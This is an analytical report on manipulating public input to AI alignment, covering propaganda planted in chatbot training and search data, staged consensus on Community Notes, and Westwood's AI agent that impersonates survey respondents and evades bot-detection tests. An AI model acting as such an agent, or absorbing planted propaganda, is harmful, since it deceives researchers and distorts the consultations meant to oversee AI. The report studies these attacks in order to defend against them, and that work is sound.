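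Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked about 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33.55% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was already spreading, so the 33.55% rate doesn't measure how often Russian propaganda appears in chatbots' ordinary answers. NewsGuard also withheld the results for individual chatbots, so outsiders can't check whether those that searched the web did worse.

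Critics of the grooming theory think gaps in good sources explain much of this. If reputable outlets have never covered an obscure false story, a chatbot searching for it may find little except Pravda pages. It then repeats what it finds, and would do so even if nobody had tried to manipulate it. These critics think the remedy is for reputable outlets to report more on neglected subjects, and that warnings about grooming exaggerate what hostile actors can do.

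Later evidence supports part of the grooming theory. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group that investigates disinformation, found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training, and reports further signs that models had absorbed them. This makes it more likely that the text reaches models through training, but it doesn't show how much of NewsGuard's 33% came from there. The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist would get the best results by writing about topics nobody else covers. Asking the same questions with web search turned on and off would help separate them.

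### Whether planting text is cheaper than attacking a consultation

NewsGuard calls the Pravda network "well-funded", but there is no reliable figure for its budget. The US broadband industry's campaign paid 50 cents for each fake comment, and at that price 3.6 million articles would cost $1.8 million. Copying existing articles with software probably costs far less per item. The network also doesn't need to register accounts, pass identity checks or meet a deadline, and the same pages can reach several companies' models at once.

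Attacking a vote could take even fewer resources if the attacker can get into it. In the example based on Anthropic's experiment, four votes were enough to block a popular rule. But the attacker would have to wait for a vote and get past the developer's staff, and success would affect only that developer's models.

The choice depends mostly on what the government wants. If it wants chatbots to repeat a false story about the disputed island, planting text is probably the better choice, especially if few other sources discuss the story. If it wants them to refuse to discuss who governs the island, even a million articles may not help, because refusing is a matter of the model's behavior rather than the information it draws on. The government would need to influence the developer's rules, or perhaps the ratings used in training. Russia's propagandists already had the articles, so feeding them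 to AI models too would have cost little.

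## Community Notes and the requirement of agreement across camps

In most of the attacks described so far, an attacker adds votes, ratings or comments until the total moves. Bridging counters this by ranking items according to the support they get from people who usually disagree, so a large group that thinks alike gains little. The group-aware consensus score in Anthropic's experiment is one version of this idea. The largest live test is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, where partisans have had years to look for weaknesses.

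Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context to it, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if enough raters with different views find it helpful, a rule known as bridging. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch and at first used a simple majority. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, date the switch to bridging to March 2022. Meta, TikTok and Google have since launched similar systems. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study, covers 423,915 notes from the seven months to March 2026, plus 35.5 million ratings and 1.4 million enrolled participants. AI accounts wrote 7.4% of the notes, but people still did the rating.

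### How X scores a note

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core of the scoring model, which predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The global average is a single number for the whole site. Leniency is how much more readily this rater clicks "helpful" than others do. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. The model predicts a higher rating when the two signs match and a lower one when they differ. Quality is the approval left over after accounting for the other terms.

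Users don't tell X their politics. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best predict those ratings, and repeats the calculation every hour. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that plus and minus have no fixed political meaning, although the main division is usually between left and right.

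*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note needs a quality score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 before X will show it. The note must also pass several other checks. The software penalises large values of both scores, and the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint. So when a shared viewpoint could explain why people liked a note, the software attributes most of their approval to viewpoint.

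The ratings of a single note can be plotted on a graph, with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and their rating, adjusted for the global average and their leniency, on the vertical axis. The software finds the straight line that best fits the points. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height in the middle, where a neutral rater would be, is the note's quality. If all the support comes from one end, the line can slope steeply up toward that end and still be low in the middle.

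### Why a thousand allies can lose to ten strangers

This example uses invented ratings with X's real penalties. Every rater has a viewpoint of +0.5 or −0.5, and the global average and the rater's leniency add up to 0.2. These numbers stay fixed while the software scores the note.

| Who rated the note | Share saying "helpful" | Quality | At least 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people from each side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.42 | Yes |
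| 100 people from one side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.34 | No |
| 1,000 people from one side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.35 | No |
| 1,000 from one side "helpful", 50 from the other "not helpful" | 95% | 0.30 | No |

Adding 900 supporters from the same side raises the score by about 0.01, and a million would raise it only to 0.36. The note's own viewpoint would also be around 0.9, far outside the permitted range. A simple majority vote would have published all four notes.

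The penalty on quality also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. For a note with ten real ratings to pass, the approval not explained by the other terms must average 0.76, compared with 0.44 for a note with 100 ratings. This makes it harder for a handful of accounts to get a note published, but it also delays many good notes. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it.

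### Staged disagreement

The ten raters in the first row could all belong to one person. X infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can rate older notes to make some accounts look left-wing and others right-wing. If the accounts then all support the same note, the software treats this as agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus, a term Schroeder and colleagues also use for fake agreement on social media. In a simulation by Selvam and colleagues, 100 staged accounts covered most of the range of viewpoints found among real raters.

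They then used X's published ratings up to January 2025 to calculate how many extra ratings it would take to push recent notes over the 0.40 line. Up to 10.7% of notes of below-median quality needed fewer than ten, assuming the staged accounts could take any viewpoint that real raters hold. The figure falls to 7.0% if the staged accounts are limited to the narrower range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached.

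The number of extra ratings an attacker needs depends heavily on the note's quality. Of all notes below the threshold, including those that had nearly reached it, between 27% and 32% needed fewer than ten extra ratings to reach it. In the bottom quarter the share was 1% or less, and among notes X labeled "not helpful" it was zero. An attacker could therefore promote a mediocre note that people hadn't clearly rejected, but would struggle to promote one that both sides disliked.

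Selvam and colleagues put the cost at about $30 per note, almost all of it for ten prepaid phone plans, because X requires a verified phone number. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's quality score by tilting the fitted line. Few raters would expect this, and it would make manipulation harder to recognise from the ratings alone.

The study covers only the core scoring model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Staged accounts would easily supply those four ratings, but the other two checks would make the accounts harder to reuse on many notes. The study also assumed that nobody else reacts, but a note that appears under a popular post attracts new raters, who may vote a bad note back down. However,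 the study used a simple method to choose the extra ratings, and a better method might need fewer.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. They had good reason to find the weakness because they could fix it, and they published a result unflattering to their employer. They also had an interest in presenting the fix as adequate. They ran everything offline and did not manipulate any notes on the live site.

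### Asking a sample of raters

The attack depends on attackers choosing which notes to rate. X's fix, population sample filtering, reduces the effect of that choice. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and the software now calculates a second quality score from those requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ by too much, X doesn't show the note. Everyone can still rate whatever they like, so the fix doesn't exclude genuine volunteers or slow them down.

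Suppose X asks a random 1% of contributors about a note. To get ten staged accounts into that sample, an attacker would need about a thousand, which raises the cost from $30 to roughly $3,000. This increase comes from the researchers' cost model, not from a test of the filter on X. A government could easily afford $3,000, but it would also need to keep a thousand accounts with separate phone numbers from looking connected.

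The filter Selvam and colleagues describe can only stop X from showing a note, so it can't restore a good note that a group has voted down. They acknowledge that a group can use the same tactic to keep a note off the site, which is probably easier than getting one shown.

### Voting helpful notes down

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied suppression by running X's published code on simulated ratings. Each simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. The researchers set the true quality of every note, so they could tell when the algorithm got one wrong, which is impossible with real notes. Some raters, called "bad", marked down any note good enough to publish and rated the rest honestly.

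When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordination, the system published none of the helpful notes and only unhelpful ones. X's code removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts. This worked while bad raters were rare, but failed once there were enough of them to change the verdicts they were checked against.

In other simulations, the bad raters targeted only notes with one political slant. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note with that slant and left the others untouched. Fewer bad raters were needed when the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their slant. In the worst case, 5% was enough to suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

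These percentages are hard to apply to X. Five per cent of its 1.4 million enrolled participants would be 70,000 people, but a real group might need far fewer because it can concentrate on a few notes, whereas the simulated bad raters were spread over thousands. The R Street Institute's totals work out at about 84 ratings per note, and 5% of 84 is about four, though nobody has shown that four hostile raters would be enough on the live site. The simulations also assumed, as the algorithm does, that a single number can describe a person's bias. Truong and colleagues regard the simulations as the most basic test the algorithm ought to pass.

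Goyal and colleagues trace part of the problem to equal weighting. After the software adjusts for viewpoint, it gives every rater the same influence over a note's quality score, including those whose ratings have nothing to do with quality. They propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings track the crowd's quality scores. They tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. Their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, and simulated coordinated attacks moved the scores much less. An attacker could still rate honestly for months to gain a high weight and then use it to manipulate one note, but this would take longer.

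### A pro-Conservative network and a Telegram channel

Some evidence suggests that people have tried to suppress notes on the real site. The news site Indicator found five accounts that worked together during Britain's 2024 election to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others tied to the Conservative Party. The accounts marked down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. An unusually high proportion of the notes they targeted disappeared.

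This may be the first documented organised political campaign against Community Notes, according to Indicator. Its reporters couldn't establish whether party workers, keen supporters or someone else ran the accounts. Some of the accounts' objections to the notes were correct.

In the other case, real people coordinated with very little secrecy. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, searched Telegram for requests to rate notes. A channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers, had claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note refuting this appeared within about three hours. The channel asked its subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later X stopped showing it. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and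 another called The General.

In both cases, it is hard to tell how much the groups achieved, because notes often disappear without any campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 30.2% later lost their "helpful" status. Ratings surge once a note appears, with growing support from people who think like its author and growing opposition from people who don't. Notes about politics and notes on posts by influential users are especially likely to disappear, so many of the notes on a prime minister's election posts would probably have disappeared without a campaign.

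This also makes brigades difficult to detect. A brigade would produce a sudden wave of hostile ratings from one side, but a political note usually draws the same reaction when it becomes visible. The Tow Center could identify the brigade it found because the organisers had posted their instructions in public.

### Claims that governments are doing it

No published evidence shows a foreign state manipulating Community Notes. The best-known accusations come from Elon Musk, who owns X. In December 2023, after notes appeared on his posts about an American detained in Ukraine, he wrote that one was "being gamed by state actors", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Claims ‘State Actors’ Are Manipulating Community Notes*. In February 2025, after a dispute over notes about the approval rating of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, he blamed "governments & legacy media", according to the Washington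 Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025). CJR noted that he offered no evidence for the second claim, and the posts Mediaite quotes contain none for the first. X's internal records might have supported him, but people also tend to suspect manipulation when a vote goes against them.

Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its content decisions, that it monitors contributors' behaviour and had so far detected no gaming of its notes. But Meta had run the programme only in the United States, and the board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) says the board couldn't tell whether Meta's safeguards would cope with a large operation, particularly one using AI to create and manage accounts. The board recommended that Meta initially exclude countries with a history of large, deliberate disinformation networks. Meta's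 *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, says the company will take the board's criteria into account, but doesn't commit to excluding any country.

The public data can't settle the question either. Researchers can use the ratings to look for groups that vote together, but the data doesn't show who is behind an account. The British network would look much the same in the data whether its members lived in Britain or Russia.

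### When the camps agree about the wrong thing

Bridging also depends on finding the relevant disagreement. X's model describes each person's viewpoint with one number, so it can represent only one main division. The Oversight Board gives the example of a country where people argue about politics but rate notes mostly by whether the post supports a particular football star. The software would then look for agreement between the star's fans and critics, and a note that pleased both could pass even if it appealed to only one political party.

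A more serious danger is that the main camps may share a prejudice. If two large groups disagree on most issues but both dislike a religious minority, both may rate a misleading note about that minority as helpful, and the software would count this as bridging. The minority could object only through its own raters, and it may have few.

Researchers disagree about whether to add more dimensions. Experts told the board that nothing technical prevents it. Selvam and colleagues worry that the software would start bridging differences that don't matter, such as tone or a taste for jokes. Goyal and colleagues add that most raters have seen less than 1% of the notes, which leaves little data for estimating several viewpoints each. They also note that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. This is a good argument for using one dimension when Americans vote on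 American politics, but a weaker one for a chatbot used in a hundred countries.

The government with a claim to the disputed island could take advantage of this without any fake accounts. Suppose the company holds its vote in a country where left and right disagree about almost everything except the island, which neither cares about. A statement that the chatbot should avoid "taking sides" on the island's status would sound reasonable to both and score very well. Only the islanders would object strongly, and there might be three of them in the vote. Bridging keeps one large camp from outvoting another, but it does much less to protect people who belong to neither.

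### From fact-checks to rules for AI

Any process that infers people's camps from their votes is also vulnerable to staged disagreement. The problem may be worse on a site like Polis. On X, a rater needs a history of ratings before the software can place them in a camp, and building one for several accounts takes time. Polis places participants by their votes in the current conversation, so an attacker could stage a viewpoint and use it within an hour.

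On X, a group can also remove a note by withdrawing one side's apparent support, much as a few hostile votes in one group could block a popular rule in the example based on Anthropic's experiment.

A manipulated note, though, misleads the readers of one post, and raters can reverse the decision until X locks the note's status two weeks after it was written. Decisions about a constitution are rare, and a bad rule could affect every conversation a model has until the developer revises it. X also makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, which gives it many chances to notice the same accounts appearing together, whereas an attacker in a one-off vote may need each account only once.

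Outsiders can also compare fact-checks with the evidence. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. A check like that would probably reveal it if manipulated notes became common. Outsiders can't check in a similar way whether a chatbot ought to put free speech above politeness, so a rule adopted through fake agreement might look no different from one that people really wanted.

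However, the organisers of a vote on AI rules have much more time than X. Selvam and colleagues considered raising the 0.40 threshold, demanding more ratings and adding tests to keep out automated accounts, but were wary of all three because X needs to correct false posts within hours. A developer writing a constitution could adopt all three measures and wait a month for the result. Its staff could also examine every rule that passed or narrowly failed, which X could not do for 400,000 notes.

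A democratic alignment process could also borrow X's sampling by giving each participant a random set of statements to vote on instead of letting them choose. This would stop a small group from concentrating on one rule. It works less well when the attacker already controls a good share of the participants. If 5% of them are planted, about 5% of the people who see any given statement will be planted too.

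## Recruited panels and random selection

On an open voting site, an attacker with 200 accounts can cast 200 votes. If an organiser chooses the participants, the attacker can still put 200 accounts forward but no longer decides how many are selected. This helps more when the pool of candidates is harder to join. An attacker can sign up for an opt-in panel, which is a survey company's pool of paid respondents. Sortition selects people at random from a population list, which an attacker can't join just by signing up.

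Suppose a survey company has 200,000 members and an attacker controls 2,000 of the accounts. A random selection of 1,000 members will include about ten of the attacker's accounts, and the attacker can roughly double that number by registering another 2,000. Suppose instead that a foreign government has 2,000 loyal agents in a country that uses sortition, selecting panels at random from its 20 million adults. A panel of 1,000 will include at least one agent about one time in ten, and the government can improve its odds only by recruiting more citizens.

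### OpenAI's survey and the Global Dialogues

About a third of the thousand participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey lived in the US, and participants came originally from more than 50 countries. OpenAI did not say who recruited them, so outsiders can't judge how hard it would have been for an attacker to join. The design did limit an attacker's influence. Participants didn't choose their own prompts, and about 17 people judged the average prompt, according to Hitzig and colleagues. If an attacker had planted 50 people among the thousand and they were spread evenly, fewer than one of them, on average, would have judged each prompt.

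In a follow-up published in January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria from the first survey predicted which answers people would prefer. They asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. In both groups, the answer that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of the comparisons. The same method could serve as a security check, because a second panel recruited separately should disagree with the first if intruders distorted the first panel's results. This check would be more likely to reveal a broad distortion than a single planted rule. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, that it is still investing in this work, which it calls collective alignment.

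The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs a larger series, the *Global Dialogues*. For each round, the survey company Prolific supplies the participants, who spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for group discussion. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) lists seven rounds of 971 to 1,280 people, about 7,500 in all, but CIP's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues that year. The review lists Meta, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among the users of the results. CIP wants the dialogues to feed into decisions about releasing models by 2027, which would give attackers more reason to target them.

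Hadfield, who works with CIP, measured how closely the participants match the world's population. If *p* is a group's share of the sample and *q* its share of the population, the score is:

1 − ½ × (sum of |*p* − *q*| over all groups)

A perfect match scores 1. The dialogues score 0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent, but only 0.34 when the groups combine country, gender and age. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 would score about 0.79 on that measure, because there are so many groups to fill.

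An organiser can correct such gaps by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, but an attacker can exploit the correction. If a group makes up 4% of the population and 0.5% of the sample, each member's answer counts eight times, so five fake members count as forty people. Rural people are badly under-represented in online surveys, so weighting would make a fake farmer count for more than a fake student in a capital city.

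### An AI agent that fills in surveys

Until recently, an attacker who wanted fifty seats on a panel needed fifty people, or a few people manually answering under many identities. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that could do this work alone. For each survey, the agent took on an invented age, education, income, home state and party, and it remembered its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It could also imitate a person's reading speed, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

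Westwood gave the AI agent 20 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots, 300 times each. It made ten errors in 6,000 attempts. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Other questions asked for things few people can do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of these, as an ordinary person would.

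Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. So few are enough because an attacker only has to close the gap between the candidates, and a lead of one percentage point among 1,600 people is 16 people. Questions with lopsided results are much safer. If 800 of 1,000 panel members support a rule, it takes 600 fake votes to bring its support down to half.

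Westwood could bias the agent's answers in favor of a foreign government by adding one sentence to its instructions. Asked to name America's main military rival, the agent chose China 86% of the time, but only 12% of the time after it was told never to answer in a way that was negative toward China. It also answered in proper English when its instructions were in Russian, Mandarin or Korean, so an operator wouldn't need good English.

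Westwood did not test the agent in a live panel. An attacker would also have to open accounts with the panel company and have the company select them for the right survey. Westwood thinks polls that draw their samples from lists of addresses are probably immune.

### Whether such agents are already in the panels

According to Dutwin (2026), in *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research*, most companies running large opt-in panels quickly assured researchers that other panels might have the problem but theirs did not. Dutwin also runs a panel, at the research organisation NORC.

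Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed objection in *Reply to Westwood*. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply. They distinguish a person who uses a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that stays undetected in a panel for months. Westwood demonstrated only the second. A company like Prolific also tracks each member's identity, device and past behaviour, and looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction still holds. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the code. According to Westwood's draft, only the scripts for entering answers into the survey site were withheld, to prevent misuse.

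Real participants' use of chatbots is a bigger problem in consultations on AI rules than in most surveys. If a participant asks ChatGPT to write the criteria they submit to OpenAI, the company receives its own model's opinions as if they were the public's. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions.

In October 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested seven platforms for AI agents in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people tested in person, and kept the five that best told people from agents. The best one checked typing, for example whether the keystrokes were too fast or too even. Another hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

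Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, a difference that is not statistically significant, and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Verasight, a panel company that had replied to Westwood in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), had a rate of 8.6%, significantly above the in-person rate. Some of those who failed may be people who pasted text or looked up answers.

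The suspect responses changed the results when Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents found it much more acceptable than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test. If the suspect responses came from AI agents, those agents defended AI without anyone having told them to.

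A study by Prolific was more reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who are probably the most reliable. In both studies, MTurk's rate was far higher than the other suppliers', so the choice of supplier matters a lot.

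Neither study found signs of government involvement. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe the people who deploy these agents as participants trying to earn a few dollars. Much of the fraud doesn't involve AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money, some from ineligible countries, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs for sale. A foreign government could buy accounts in the same market.

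### Why a government could ignore the cost

Zhang and colleagues doubt that many agents escaped their tests. Outside experts who did not know the tests built six agents, and the tests caught all six every time. Another expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that the tests never caught, though it did not try to evade one of the five, reCAPTCHA. That agent took almost three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 per response, while the survey paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money with it.

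This is a good argument about fraud, but a government isn't trying to make a profit. At $6.23 each, the 52 responses needed to flip the most resistant of Westwood's polls would have cost about $324. The accounts would be harder to get than the money, since each needs an identity and a credible history, and the company has to select enough of them. The attacker would also have to learn the tests, which it could do by having a real person take part in one round and save every page. Organisers should therefore change the tests each round, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

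Stricter screening also excludes real people. The Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* applied three screening methods to the same 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. Of these, 82% passed trap questions, 52% passed an automated system, and only 36% could be matched to a voter file. Voter files omit people who aren't registered to vote, so an organiser who relied on one would lose many honest participants along with the bogus ones.

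### Drawing names from a list of everyone

Random selection addresses coordinated manipulation before anyone answers a question because, as Pew points out, bad actors cannot select themselves to take part. According to Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), the US pollsters' association says researchers should avoid calling opt-in samples representative. CIP nevertheless calls the Global Dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI.

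CIP has a point, because representativeness and security are different, and an opt-in sample can resemble the world fairly well while still being easy to join. The World Values Survey uses random sampling, but Hadfield gives it only 0.20 on the measure that combines country, gender and age, compared with 0.34 for the dialogues, mainly because it covers fewer countries. A global organiser also can't use sortition in the strict sense, since no complete list of the world's population exists. Within one country, random selection is feasible even without a register. Taiwan, for example, recruited an assembly in 2024 by texting random phone numbers.

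Sortition doesn't guarantee that every participant is honest. Suppose 0.1% of a population are hostile agents, and an organiser draws an assembly of 100 people. The chance that it contains at least one agent is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

That assumes everyone who receives an invitation accepts it. In practice most people decline, while an agent would be delighted to come. If 5% of honest people accept and every agent does, the agents' share of those who accept is:

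0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

There is then about an 86% chance that an assembly of 100 drawn from the people who accept contains at least one agent. The next table shows how quickly the chance falls for larger numbers of agents in the assembly.

| Agents among the 100 members | If everyone accepts | If 5% of honest people and all agents accept |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 9.5% | 86% |
| At least 5 | 1 in 14 million | 4.8% |
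| At least 10 | Practically zero | 1 in 34,000 |
| At least 51, a majority | Practically zero | Less than 1 in 10⁵⁸ |

An organiser should therefore expect an agent or two and choose rules that they can't exploit. A unanimity rule would give a single agent a veto, while a two-thirds majority would leave two agents with very little power unless the vote was close. Raising the share of honest invitees who accept from 5% to 20% would also reduce the chance of having any agent on the panel from 86% to 39%, so paying members properly and covering their childcare is partly a security measure.

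The assumption of 0.1% is also pessimistic, because in a country with 20 million adults it means that 20,000 people would do as a foreign government asks. It would be much cheaper for the government to wait for the draw and then approach the 100 members, if it could learn who they were.

### What is left to attack

An attacker who can't get supporters onto a panel can try to influence what its members read and hear. Neither OpenAI nor CIP has reported such an attempt.

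A foreign actor could try to influence a panel through the questions it is asked. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it got. CIP invites AI companies, civic groups and governments to submit questions for the Global Dialogues and helps to word them. The government with a claim to the disputed island could openly submit a question about whether chatbots should "respect how each country describes its own territory", which sounds much more agreeable than asking whether they should repeat a government's claims. CIP's staff might well notice the slant, but only if they knew about the dispute.

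Expert witnesses are another target, and a fake research institute like those Russian operators ran in Latin America could supply one. A facilitator who keeps cutting off one side affects only the people at that table, while whoever writes the summary of the day's discussion affects the whole assembly. CIP uses AI to help with facilitation and translation, so a slanted translation could reach every speaker of a language at once.

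Recruiters can be a weak point. *We, the Internet*, a global dialogue on internet policy, left recruitment to partner organisations in each country. According to Participedia, the partners had to balance participants' age, gender, education and other traits. A partner under government pressure could meet every one of those targets and still invite only people the government trusts.

Members also read things outside the meetings. This hardly matters for a survey that takes under an hour, but a longer process gives outsiders time to influence them. In 2026, 105 people from more than 60 countries met online twice a week for seven weeks to discuss food and climate (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). An operator who knew their names could have spent those weeks sending them articles, advertisements and friendly messages. Material written for 105 known readers may be more persuasive than posts aimed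 at a whole country.

Organisers can keep the members' names secret until the end, though this makes it harder for journalists to check that the members exist. Organisers can also publish the briefings, invite opposing experts, move facilitators between tables and release recordings. All of this takes time and money, and little of it fits into a 30-minute online survey.

### People who were never invited

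A panel of 1,000 leaves out almost everyone. In a comment on CIP's review, one reader complained that CIP controls the topics, the participants and the format, and that many people are never heard. The reader was promoting a rival project, a permanent, unmoderated database where anyone could post any opinion. That database would be very easy to flood, but the complaint is fair.

Random selection can exclude small minorities for the same reason that it excludes foreign agents, which is that a small group is unlikely to have a member drawn. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no member in an assembly of 100. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the chance is about 90%. Reserving seats for small minorities would help, but somebody would have to decide which groups deserve them, and a foreign government could then concentrate on influencing those groups.

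A better reply is to let anyone propose rules and have a randomly selected group vote on them. The islanders could then propose a rule about how a chatbot should describe their home, even if none of them were selected. An attacker could also propose rules, but submitting 10,000 copies of one would not give the attacker any votes.

CIP came fairly close to this in 2023. For its *AI Risk Prioritization*, a project with OpenAI, 1,000 Americans chosen to match the country's demographics submitted statements about making AI safe and ranked them. But people outside the panel could not submit statements.

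Opening proposals to the public would bring back part of the flooding problem. If contractors post 40,000 entries and real visitors post 600, an assembly that reads 100 entries at random can expect to see one or two real ones. Merging duplicates would help only if the contractors repeated themselves. The organiser should publish both the full and merged lists, so that the islanders can object if their proposal disappears. It could also limit each person to three proposals, but only if it could tell people apart.

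## Identity checks, from Idena and World ID to state digital identity

An open site can limit each person to one vote, or to three proposals, if it can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. Idena, an online network, tried to do this by making everyone take a test at the same time. World ID scans people's irises. Citizen-initiative sites in Estonia and Latvia have people log in with an identity that a government or bank has already checked. These checks make it harder for one operator to invent a thousand people. But operators on Idena paid real people instead, and police in Singapore have arrested suspected traders in World ID accounts.

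### Idena's simultaneous tests

Idena launched in August 2019 as a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain without a central authority. It was meant to give every person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards, paid in its own digital currency. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the network from its launch to a crisis in May 2022.

To keep an Idena account, a person had to solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Other participants made the puzzles, which showed a set of pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story. Everyone took the test at the same time, once every one to three weeks, so one person could not take it for a large number of accounts. The researchers heard of a few very quick people who managed two accounts, or in rare cases three.

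Douceur concluded that a system without a trusted authority would need to check all identities at once, and Idena did this. No bot managed to create fake accounts during the study period. AI models have since become much better at interpreting pictures, so Idena's picture puzzles would probably give far less protection now.

Idena also made accounts risky to buy. It locked 20% of each account's earnings, and anyone who withdrew that money lost the account. A seller who kept a copy of the private key, the secret code that controls an account, could take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked money. The buyer would also have to find someone to pass the next test.

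Operators got around this by paying people to keep taking the tests. The reward for each round ranged from $1.60 to $98, with a median of $14, for roughly 15 minutes of work. The researchers put median hourly wages at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so an operator in either country could pay the local rate, hold the keys and keep the rest of the reward. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people. Some operators gave recruits modified software that hid the keys. An operator in Egypt shared pictures of children taking the tests.

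### How 23 operators came to control 40% of the accounts

In March 2021 Idena let accounts join pools openly, partly to make hidden groups visible. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In every one, they found signs that an outsider held the members' keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once and sending their earnings to one address. Transfers between pools suggested that some had the same owner, which left 23 separate operators. These operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The largest three controlled about 19% of the accounts.

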